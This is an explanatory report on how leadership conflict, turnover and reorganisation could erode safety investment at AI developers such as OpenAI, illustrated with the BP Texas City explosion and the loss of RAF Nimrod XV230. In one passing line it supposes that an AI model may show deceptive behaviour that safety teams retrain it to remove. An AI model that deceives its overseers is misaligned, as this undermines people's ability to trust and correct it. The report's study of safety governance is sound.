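# Leadership Conflict and Safety Investment at AI Developers

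## How leadership conflict could reduce safety investment

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI employ people to find out whether a model could cause serious harm and to prevent it. Their work costs money and can delay a release, so it depends on decisions that senior managers can reverse. Leadership conflict is an open dispute over who controls an organisation or what it should prioritise, including the departures and reorganisation that follow. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company reinstated him within four days, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Those events made it a pressing question whether such conflict leaves safety work with fewer people, less computing power, less time and less authority. Investigators of accidents at a refinery, on a military aircraft and at an oil well had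 already faced much the same question.

### Conflict, turnover, reorganisation and distraction

Accounts of a corporate crisis tend to conflate disputes over control, executive turnover, reorganisation and distraction. A dispute over control is a contest between directors, executives or owners about who decides. Executive turnover is the replacement of senior managers, which can happen without a dispute, as when a research director retires. Reorganisation changes who reports to whom and which team holds which task. Distraction means that senior managers are occupied with something other than running the organisation, and a lawsuit or a merger can cause it as easily as a boardroom fight.

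Technology companies often reorganise without any visible struggle for power. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly ethics staff at technology companies, and several said teams were often reshuffled. One intern's team had three bosses in three months. Studies of turnover or reorganisation are therefore only partly relevant to leadership conflict, since a reorganisation may split a safety team without any dispute, and a short board dispute may leave safety teams unchanged.

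### What safety investment consists of

Safety investment is the staff, computing power, time and decision-making authority that an organisation gives to preventing serious harm. Staff includes, for example, the number of researchers who test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Computing power means the share of the company's chips that safety teams may use, for instance to retrain a model repeatedly and see whether a fix for deceptive behaviour keeps working. Safety teams also need access to the systems they assess. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics teams, one participant described product teams that didn't give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched the one customers used.

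Testing time is the interval between finishing a model and releasing it. A team that needs four weeks to probe a model and gets one will probably skip the slow tests. Authority is the power to delay a release, for example until someone has dealt with a failed test. Some developers include this authority in their safety frameworks, the published rules for testing models and deciding whether to train or release them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that gives separate risk teams authority to intervene in development timelines and launches. It scored the framework zero for audit and for board oversight, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the teams could use their authority.

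The four parts may not rise or fall together. A company can hire more safety researchers while taking away their say over releases, in which case headcount would be a misleading measure of its safety investment. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teamers (people who attack an AI system to find its weaknesses), links the effectiveness of their work to resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities.

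Erosion here means a fall in safety investment, or in how well people do safety work, relative to the risk they are managing. Erosion can therefore happen even if a team stays the same size, because the models it tests may become much more dangerous.

### Four possible mechanisms

The loss of a sponsor is the most direct route. A sponsor is a senior person with enough influence to win resources for a team. The sequence would run as follows:

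1. A safety team brings in no revenue and has few formal powers, so it relies on its sponsor.
2. The sponsor leaves, or loses standing, in a leadership dispute.
3. At the next meeting on budgets, chips or launch dates, nobody of equal rank argues the team's case.
4. Other teams take the resources, possibly without anyone having decided to cut safety.

The first step has good support. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when an ethical problem stood in the way of a product launch. Other interviewees got things done through personal relationships and allies in middle management. The study did not follow a team through the loss of a sponsor, so the later steps are inferences.

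Leadership conflict can also reduce safety investment more slowly, by distracting the few people who can accept a bad test result, pay for a fix or move a launch date. They may delay those decisions or make them with less scrutiny. When managers stop asking about safety, their subordinates notice and turn to whatever the managers do ask about. In *The differential impact of organizational restructuring and downsizing*, Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues (2023) make a version of this argument about the Norwegian petroleum industry, where managers busy carrying out a change may have less attention for safety. Their survey found lower safety ratings among workers who had been through a reorganisation, but it did not measure managers' attention, and other mechanisms could explain the result.

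Responsibility can also become unclear. If a manager who approved safety tests leaves and two teams each inherit part of the job, each may assume that the other has run a particular test, or neither may know who can stop a launch. Knowledge is lost too. The intern with three bosses could not find out what earlier staff had learned, although knowing it might have prevented repeated work. Ali and colleagues add that reorganisation could break the relationships ethics staff depend on, which is plausible but based on a handful of interviews. *Minimum Viable Ethics* gives a closer example of the outcome, in which product teams settled ethical questions without consulting the ethics team, in some cases because of organisational dysfunction.

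Finally, staff may stop raising concerns. People who have watched colleagues lose a power struggle have reason to fear for their own jobs, and a warning that delays a product can look like disloyalty. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed 786 employees in 24 US organisations and 563 in 20 Italian ones. Employees with low job insecurity reported nearly all the accidents they had experienced, and the number of unreported accidents rose with insecurity. The study concerned workplace accidents. The effect could well be larger at an AI developer, because a doubt about an AI model is easier to keep quiet than an injury, but nobody has measured it there in this way.

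A company can suppress warnings about risk without any conflict among its leaders. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll, Smart and colleagues blame a focus on short-term profit and a culture that rejected bad news.

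### Rival explanations

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation for reduced safety investment, since a company racing to release a model before its competitors may shorten testing whatever the state of its board. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff commonly report understaffed teams and deadlines that allow only superficial checks. Because such shortages are normal, finding an under-resourced safety team after a leadership dispute is weak evidence that the dispute was responsible, unless the team had more resources before it. Schedule pressure has also reduced safety work outside AI. In an example from Kroll and colleagues,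 the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* during the Cold War to return it to service sooner, and later lost the vessel.

The effects of budget cuts are harder to isolate because cuts often come with reorganisation. Mathisen and colleagues separated the two by asking workers about each. They measured safety climate, which is employees' perception of how much priority the organisation gives to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2017, workers who had experienced neither change gave an average score of 4.18. The average was 4.00 for those who had experienced only a reorganisation, 4.00 for those who had experienced only staff cuts, and 3.73 for those who had experienced both. The gap of 0.45 for workers who had experienced both is larger than the two separate gaps of 0.18 added together, so cuts and reorganisation seem to make each other's effects worse.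 Both changes followed a fall in the oil price from about $100 to $30 a barrel. A shortage of money at an AI developer could similarly lead to both a fight among executives and a smaller safety team, without either causing the other.

The decline may also have begun before the conflict. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), guidance for major-hazard industries from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, starts from the premise that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that major accidents frequently surprise managers who sincerely believed their controls were working. A leadership crisis draws journalists and regulators to a company, where they may discover a weakness that is several years old but easily mistaken for a new one.

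A dispute about safety can also cause the leadership conflict. For example, a safety director might find that testing time has halved and complain to the board, which divides the board. An observer could wrongly conclude that the conflict caused the cut in testing. OpenAI's 2023 dispute may not be an example, although it resembles one. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed it for the company's board, found that Sam Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, according to the summary that OpenAI published.

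Conflict could even improve safety if it replaces leaders who neglected it with ones who repair a weak system. Singh, Maistrello and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on senior managers and workplace safety in *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health*. They concluded that managers can improve results through clear direction, visible involvement and steady oversight, while overconfidence and a focus on short-term results were associated with more injuries. They also found that a longer tenure for the chief executive can help, which suggests that replacing even a poor leader has a drawback. Whether conflict helps or harms safety probably depends on who wins the dispute and how good the safety system was beforehand.

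### Tests for each case

Three tests help to separate these explanations. The first is whether safety investment fell after the conflict began. This requires a dated measurement from before the dispute and further measurements well after it, since a company that sets budgets once a year may not cut a team for months.

Another test is whether documents show how the conflict reduced safety investment. If a safety team lost its sponsor, records should show who had argued for the team, who left, and how its next allocation of staff or chips changed. If responsibility for safety became unclear, organisation charts and release approvals should lack a named person responsible for it. This test matters most when several explanations predict the same fall in investment.

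The remaining test is whether comparison cases declined too. These are similar organisations without the suspected cause, used to judge what would have happened anyway. In the Norwegian survey, for example, the average safety-climate score among workers reporting both reorganisation and staff cuts fell by 0.23 between 2015 and 2017, from 3.96 to 3.73. Among workers reporting neither, it fell by 0.03, from 4.21 to 4.18. Industry-wide trends do not readily explain the difference of 0.20. This estimate is rough because the two groups contained different people in different years, and unhappy workers may be more likely to report a disruptive change.

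AI developers are hard to compare with each other because there are few of them and they hire from each other. A safety researcher who leaves one company during a dispute may join the company it is being compared with, which lowers safety staffing at the first and raises it at the second.

### Why accident investigations cannot supply a rate

Accident investigators often obtain internal papers and interview the people involved, so their reports are among the best sources for tracing how leadership conflict or reorganisation can lead to an accident. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because they have a selection bias towards organisations that had an accident and cover no others.

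Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants and ten of them have a major accident, eight after a reorganisation. If 800 plants had reorganised, the accident rate would be 1% both among them (8 in 800) and among the rest (2 in 200), so reorganisation would have no association with accidents. If only 200 had reorganised, the rates would be 4% and 0.25%, a sixteenfold difference. The ten investigation reports could be identical in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether reorganisation is associated with accidents.

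Reorganisations can be common whether or not an accident follows. In all seven surveys that Mathisen and colleagues used, from 2007 to 2019, more than half of the workers in the safety-climate comparison reported a reorganisation in the previous year, and in 2017 about three quarters did. Some of these changes were minor, but anyone investigating an accident on a Norwegian platform in 2017 would very likely have found a recent reorganisation, whether or not it had contributed. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says that even within a single accident it can be difficult to tell a precursor from a coincidence, and that disputes over legal liability can obscure the causes further.

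### Leading and lagging indicators

Because disasters are rare, detecting erosion requires measuring something else. Leading indicators measure the condition of safeguards before any accident, while lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened. HSE advises companies to use both for each important safeguard, because companies that rely on failure counts learn of a weakness only after something has gone wrong, and whether that failure is minor or catastrophic is often a matter of chance.

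The boundary is less tidy than the names suggest. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, showed that the guidance classifies an alarm that fails during a routine test as a leading indicator in one place and a lagging one in another. He distinguished three kinds of measure, which have plausible equivalents in AI:

| What it measures | Chemical plant | AI developer (illustration) |
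|---|---|---|
| Whether safety work took place | Share of alarm tests completed on schedule | Share of planned tests completed before release |
| What that work found | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Share of safeguards that testers manage to defeat |
| Failures in normal use | Alarms that fail during operation | Safeguards that users defeat after release |

Under the definitions above, completed tests and test results are leading indicators, and failures in normal use are lagging ones. Hopkins cares less about the label than about whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A single plant may go decades without an explosion, so the absence of explosions is weak evidence of its condition, but leaks may happen often enough to give a useful rate.

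The events must also concern the right hazard. Process safety means preventing rare, catastrophic failures in hazardous operations, rather than everyday injuries such as falls. Before the explosion at its gas plant in Longford, Australia, Esso had an excellent record there on injuries that kept people off work, but it managed the plant's major hazards poorly. Similarly, a fall in the number of offensive chatbot replies would be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack.

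Another weakness of lagging indicators during a leadership conflict is that many depend on staff reporting incidents. If job insecurity suppresses reporting in the way Probst and colleagues found, a drop in recorded incidents after dismissals could mean either that fewer incidents occurred or that staff reported fewer of them.

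## BP's Texas City refinery: frequent changes of manager before the 2005 explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. In the previous six years the refinery had gone through a merger, several reorganisations and a rapid succession of managers. It had also had deep budget cuts, which makes it hard to say how much the upheaval contributed to the explosion. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

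### What exploded

Operators were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid was normally about 6.5 feet deep, but shortly after 1 p.m. it had reached 158 feet. A miscalibrated gauge showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm had failed to sound.

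The liquid then spilled over the top into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. These discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, which also filled. Many refineries connect such drums to a flare, which burns off the vapour safely, but this drum had only a stack open to the air. In its public summary, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) calculated that about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

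### Reorganisation after the Amoco merger

Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP on 31 December 1998. It had a central process safety group in Chicago, which wrote detailed standards. BP preferred to leave most decisions to its business units, of which it created about 120, including Texas City. The people responsible for process safety then moved repeatedly:

| Date | Change | Position of process safety staff |
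|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | Amoco owns the refinery | A central group in Chicago answers to a senior vice-president |
| 1999 | BP takes over | BP disbands the group and keeps one adviser in London; business units take on most of the work |
| 2000 | BP reorganises again | The refinery's process safety department answers to the manager of engineering and inspection |
| 2001 | BP combines the refinery with four chemical plants | A shared services group covers all five sites |
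| 2004 | BP dissolves the combined complex | The staff join a new health, safety, security and environment department under a new manager |

From 2001 to 2004, the process safety specialists did not report directly to the person running the refinery. To get a unit shut down or a repair paid for, they would have had to persuade a leader who was not their boss and might soon be gone. BP also transferred management of the unit that exploded from the refinery to the chemicals business in 2001, and back to the refinery in April 2004, eleven months before the explosion.

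After the accident, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel and chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, five of them from 2001 to 2003, or about one every seven months. The panel also concluded that BP's structure had produced "weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions.

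The departures investigators described were ordinary career moves. One leader left to run another BP refinery, one retired, and one moved to another refinery because BP was abolishing the post. The Texas City case is therefore evidence about executive turnover and reorganisation, and only indirectly about leadership conflict.

Turnover may have mattered more at BP than elsewhere. According to CBS News, the Baker Panel found that the company gave refinery managers substantial discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. When so much depends on one manager's judgement, a new manager can easily drop what the last one started.

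### The Telos warning

In late 2004 the refinery's leader asked the Telos Group, a consultancy, to survey its safety culture and report the "brutal facts". The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. After they reported in January 2005, the refinery's managers asked them what made safety so difficult at Texas City in particular. Weeks before the explosion, the consultants replied that they had "never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes" in so short a time. They cited the Amoco merger, the turnover under BP and the difficulty of governing the combined complex.

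They gave two reasons why this was dangerous. Safety initiatives lasted only as long as the leaders who launched them. Managers also found it more acceptable to save money on maintenance when the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". The second reason adds an incentive problem to the four mechanisms described earlier. A manager who expects to leave within a year gets the credit for a saving, while a successor deals with any breakdown. This can happen even if nobody is distracted and no safety team has lost its sponsor.

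The consultants' warning is valuable because they gave it before the accident, without hindsight, but it was still a judgement based on interviews and their experience of other clients. Their survey also identified pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing, rather than turnover, as the major causes of accidents at the site. ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture* reports that auditors reached a similar view of turnover in June 2005, when they found that managers moved on so often that some never understood their units well. The auditors already knew about the explosion, so hindsight may have influenced their view.

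### How the changes reached the plant

In 1999 BP's executives in London told the refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City's managers responded in part by agreeing to abolish the refinery's central training organisation. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department for the Texas City area shrank from 28 people to eight, and its budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million. Computer lessons replaced classroom teaching, a change that the head of the department described as a business decision to minimise costs. The control-room operators had no simulator for practising emergencies, and BP did not teach them the hazards of overfilling a tower.

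The cuts also left fewer people at the controls. In 1999 the refinery merged two control-room jobs into one, and it later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. BP estimated that running all three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, and a start-up takes far more attention. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second operator for start-ups, but managers did not provide one for the part of the unit that exploded. The operator on duty on the day of the explosion had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

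Supervision also failed when the day supervisor left for a family emergency and it was unclear who had taken over. The other supervisor on shift had come from the neighbouring chemical plant after 25 years there and knew little about the unit. The immediate reason for the failure was that managers had not assigned a qualified substitute, though it also looks like the confusion over responsibility that a reorganisation can cause.

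Maintenance had been getting worse since the 1990s. In 2002 BP's vice-president for refining asked how the site had got into such a poor state, and staff traced its history back to when Amoco owned the refinery. They found that capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and total maintenance spending by 41% during the 1990s. They linked the refinery's problems with reliability and equipment condition directly to the cuts in maintenance spending. Before the 2005 start-up, managers knew that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve were faulty, but they went ahead without repairs.

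The blowdown drum has the longest history, with the original dating from the 1950s. Amoco's safety standard required refineries to convert such drums to a flare or a closed system during major modifications. In 1993 Amoco declined to fund a $400 million project that would have eliminated them. When the drum needed extensive repair in 1997, Amoco replaced it with a similar one, still without a flare. These decisions came before the merger, when the central process safety group in Chicago still existed, so neither BP's reorganisations nor the later turnover can explain them.

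BP then passed up further opportunities to connect the unit to a flare. In January 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether it should also serve this unit. Leaving this unit out would allow a smaller line and save $150,000, and the refinery's operations manager told them to "bank the savings". BP considered a flare again in another project later that year, but the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, and in 2003 managers limited it to work needed to comply with rules on benzene waste. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board determined that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

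The operations manager who was running the refinery left later in 2002, which fits the Telos account of managers leaving problems to their successors. However, the recorded reasons for not connecting the unit to the flare line were financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulations.

### Why falling injury rates were misleading

BP's executives judged the refinery's safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of work-related injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 the site reported its lowest rate ever. That year three workers died there in two accidents, and a burst furnace pipe caused a fire that did $30 million of damage.

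Measures of process safety were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that staff closed fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said this share had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's 2003–04 bonus plan, and it counted for 10% of the bonus, compared with 50% for cost measures.

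As at Esso's Longford plant, a good injury record did not measure the risk of a major accident. Personal safety measures such as seat belts do not fix faulty gauges, and an overfilled tower may hurt nobody until the vapour ignites. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups. Nobody reported these events as safety problems, and they did not add to the injury rate. The unit's blowdown drum had also been involved in eight serious incidents since 1994, two of them with fires, and Amoco and BP investigated only three of the eight.

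The misleading figure affected what executives did. BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said they had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

BP tracked losses of containment, which would have revealed some of the danger, but did not use this data to manage the refinery. Rapid turnover probably made the injury rate a more attractive target, since it can improve during one manager's tenure, whereas a corroded pipe may not fail until the next manager arrives. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel added that a long period without a process accident can make people complacent.

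### Turnover or money?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that senior executives had not ensured that anyone evaluated the safety effects of major organisational, personnel and policy changes, and had not provided adequate resources. It listed these failures separately among the root causes and did not estimate how much each contributed.

In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated that budget cuts, staff reductions and organisational changes had all impaired process safety. It also repeated that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed such changes, and again called for regulators to require these assessments. This conclusion is about the failure to assess changes, so it does not show that fewer changes of manager would have prevented the explosion. It also holds only if BP would have acted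 on an assessment, and BP did not act when its own reviews recommended a second control-room operator.

The evidence about spending is stronger than the evidence about turnover and reorganisation, which consists largely of organisation charts and the opinions of employees, consultants and auditors. Budgets, emails and BP's own studies connect spending decisions to the loss of trainers, the merged control-room job, the poor maintenance and the missing flare. The investigators concluded that the reorganisations had weakened BP's ability to manage process safety and tended to reduce managers' accountability. They relied on general observations by Jack Philley, a process safety expert who had written about mergers, rather than a measurement made at Texas City.

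The timing also counts against turnover as the main cause. Most of the fall in spending came before the five managers of 2001–2003, and much of it happened under Amoco. Total maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003–04, although a significant part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The loss of the central process safety group, by contrast, clearly followed the merger.

BP's other refineries provide a rough comparison. The Baker Panel found significant process safety problems at all five of the company's American refineries, so manager turnover at Texas City cannot be the whole explanation. BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in 2000, and BP staff concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term cost reduction. Individual managers could still make a difference. One refinery leader considered the 25% cut of 1999 unsafe and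 refused to carry it out in full, while Texas City's fixed costs fell by about 23% in a year.

In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut in the Texas City refinery's budget for 2005. The refinery's leader, who had been in charge of the wider site since about the start of 2002, argued that this was too deep given the condition of the plant, and got less than half of the money restored. Even a manager with almost three years' experience of the site could only reduce the cut, not prevent it. More stable leadership below that level might have helped the refinery spend its money better, but it would not have made up for the missing money.

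The effects of the cuts and the upheaval cannot be fully separated, because the merger brought both. BP's chief executive set the 25% target for the newly merged company at about the same time as it was dismantling Amoco's safety organisation. Replacing the Chicago group with one adviser was both a reorganisation and a cut in safety staff that saved money. According to ISHN, a confidential BP report on who was accountable for the accident blamed a senior executive for "muddled" organisation and also found that the refinery had lacked proper maintenance for some years before 2002. Most plausibly, years of underspending created much of the hazard, and turnover and reorganisation made it less likely that anyone with enough authority would stay long enough to fix it.

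## The RAF Nimrod: eight years of reorganisation before the 2006 fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War of 1982. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he partly blamed eight years of cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence. His evidence is more specific than the evidence about reorganisation at Texas City. Chapter 13, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, lists ten ways the ministry weakened its checks on airworthiness (whether an aircraft is fit to fly), most of them with dates.

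### What happened to XV230

Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist elsewhere. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a nearby Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

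Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay in the lower fuselage. There it met a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, there is at least an even chance that no component failed.

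The hazard was already in the aircraft's design before the reorganisations that followed 1998. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, a cooling system that used its hot air in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, according to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave argues that the reorganisations made the ministry less likely to find the hazard.

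### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The operator has to identify its own hazards and show that it controls them, rather than only follow a regulator's list of rules. British law required safety cases in the nuclear industry from 1965, and in offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers now write about safety cases for advanced AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the Nimrod Review.

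The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and produced a document with serious errors:

- It credited the bay where the fire later started with a fire detection and suppression system. The bay had neither.
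- It described the hot duct as being in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the document, and very few people there knew it existed (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

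BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the company's reports, and the project team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. In Chapter 13, he explains why the ministry accepted such a poor one.

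### Cuts

The government's 1998 Strategic Defence Review cut the defence budget by 3% in real terms over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year for four years. The Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO), which employed 43,000 people, supplied and maintained equipment for all three armed services. In 2000 its first head, General Sir Sam Cowan, added a third target when he committed the DLO to cutting its output costs (the cost of delivering its support to the forces) by 20%, or £1.863 billion, by 2005–06.

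Cowan told the inquiry that he had chosen the figure himself and that it could have been 15% or 25%. He had not assessed how the target as a whole might affect safety, because he expected managers to assess each change as it came up. He also denied that the target had led directly to any cuts in budgets or staff. Haddon-Cave disagreed, arguing that the target was bound to drive cost-cutting and that separate assessments could not replace an assessment of the whole programme. The ministry deducted expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a manager who decided that a saving was unsafe would have had to find the money elsewhere.

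The DLO had achieved a reduction of only 5.6% when Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over in September 2002. British forces were already in Afghanistan and would invade Iraq six months later, though the 1998 plans had assumed they would not fight two wars at once. Pledger, a career helicopter pilot, admitted he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable, but he sped up the programme anyway. The DLO's business plan for 2003 listed 12 main risks, none of which concerned safety or airworthiness.

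### Change

The DLO opened on 1 April 2000, merging the army, navy and air force logistics organisations. The ministry also replaced departments organised by specialism, such as engineering, with about 100 project teams. Each team managed an aircraft type or other equipment throughout its life, including the budget, contracts and maintenance.

Reorganisation then continued almost without a break. By mid-2002 the DLO had launched more than 900 cost-reduction initiatives. That September it replaced its change programme with a new one and accepted a recommendation from the consultancy McKinsey to cut staff by 20–40%. In 2004 it began a "transformation" programme and expanded another to eliminate waste. It started a second phase of restructuring in 2005, and in 2006 the ministry planned a further merger.

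Haddon-Cave thought parts of the reform were overdue. His limited objection to project teams was that the ministry should have strengthened its independent checks when it created them, because a team that has to deliver on time and within budget needs outsiders to insist on safety. Instead, the ministry removed layers of management above the teams. In January 2005 the ministry's aviation safety centre reported that people saw the airworthiness system as confusing and "seemingly dysfunctional".

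### Dilution

In the 1990s the Chief Engineer of the RAF, an air marshal or above, had overall responsibility for the airworthiness of every RAF fleet and reported on it to the Air Force Board. The ministry abolished the post in 2000, just as the new project teams were gaining independence. This removed the most senior person whose main job was to argue for airworthiness.

Full airworthiness audits largely ended at about the same time. A permanent team of a wing commander and four squadron leaders had audited the groups that managed aircraft, examining samples of their decisions. The Chief Engineer had also chaired regular reviews at which the officers in charge of each aircraft type had to defend its airworthiness under questioning. Some people thought the audits added little value and that ending them would save money. Most audits between 2000 and late 2005 checked whether teams followed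 procedures, but a team could follow them and still produce a safety case full of false statements.

Increasingly junior officers chaired the Fixed Wing Airworthiness Management Group, a committee that monitored the safety of the ministry's aeroplanes. The Chief Engineer had chaired it, followed by an officer one rank lower. From January 2000 the chair was usually two ranks below the Chief Engineer, and a group captain, three ranks below, chaired the meeting of January 2004. The chair that June was a pilot with no engineering background. A less senior chair has less power to make another department spend money on a repair. Members also discussed abolishing the committee that year.

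On 1 April 2005 the ministry removed a tier of supervision. Until then, project team leaders had received their authority over airworthiness from a two-star officer (an air vice-marshal or equivalent), who was responsible for about 25 teams. Now they received it directly from four-star officers, who had far more people to oversee and often knew little about aircraft engineering. The two-star officers still made business decisions that affected the teams but were no longer accountable for the effect on airworthiness.

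The other six items on Haddon-Cave's list were:

| Change | Effect on checks |
|---|---|
| The RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety became part of a centre for all three services in 2002 | The new centre could not inspect RAF stations |
| The DLO merged technical support for land, sea and air in 2004 | Air teams were less able to analyse trends in maintenance data |
| The ministry gave less weight to engineering skills | Fewer managers could question a technical decision |
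| An RAF headquarters office that supported units shrank in about 2005 | It had audited stations and compared incidents across them |
| Managers tried to abolish a senior engineering policy post | Non-specialists might have written airworthiness policy |
| Airworthiness became one part of general health, safety and environmental management | Senior managers lost sight of its special demands |

Some of these changes came too late to explain the errors in the safety case. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case was complete by the beginning of 2005, so the removal of the two-star tier that April could not have caused them. At most, it made a correction less likely in the 17 months before the fire. Engineers resisted the abolition of the policy post, which survived until it moved to a new organisation. The abolition of the Chief Engineer and the end of full audits are much stronger evidence,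 because both came before work on the safety case began.

Haddon-Cave acknowledged that the effect of each change was hard to isolate, but he had no doubt that together the changes had seriously weakened the system. The government broadly accepted his findings. WiredGov reported that Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised for the ministry's mistakes. He also told MPs about plans for a military aviation authority, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). A minister's acceptance does not establish which checks mattered most, but changes such as a lower-ranking committee chair leave dated records, so outsiders could look for similar signs at AI developers.

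### Distraction

Group Captain George Baber led the Nimrod project team while BAE Systems was preparing the safety case. He was responsible for the fleet's engineering, spare parts, staff, finances and contracts, and his team also looked after the RAF's historic aircraft. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demand for Nimrods. In February 2003 the date for their replacements slipped from 2005 to 2009, so the team had to keep the aircraft, already more than 30 years old, flying for longer than planned. Baber's formal letter of authority in November 2003 emphasised the DLO's change programme and did not mention airworthiness until the last of its 31 paragraphs.

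Baber was also his own project engineer, the person who should defend good engineering when money and time are short. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber gave the safety case too little attention because he was preoccupied with other duties. The team's head of engineering for the aircraft was busy negotiating support contracts, so the work fell to a relatively junior safety manager whom nobody supervised adequately. The team failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully or to involve enough people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Baber's line managers were unlikely to notice these failings, since from 2002 to 2005 they were, in turn, a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot.

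Auditors did not notice either. In February 2004 they called the team's safety management system "comprehensive and robust", and another audit in September 2005 was also largely favourable. Haddon-Cave cited these audits to explain why Baber's superiors had no obvious reason to worry. The audits also fit his criticism that auditors concentrated on procedure.

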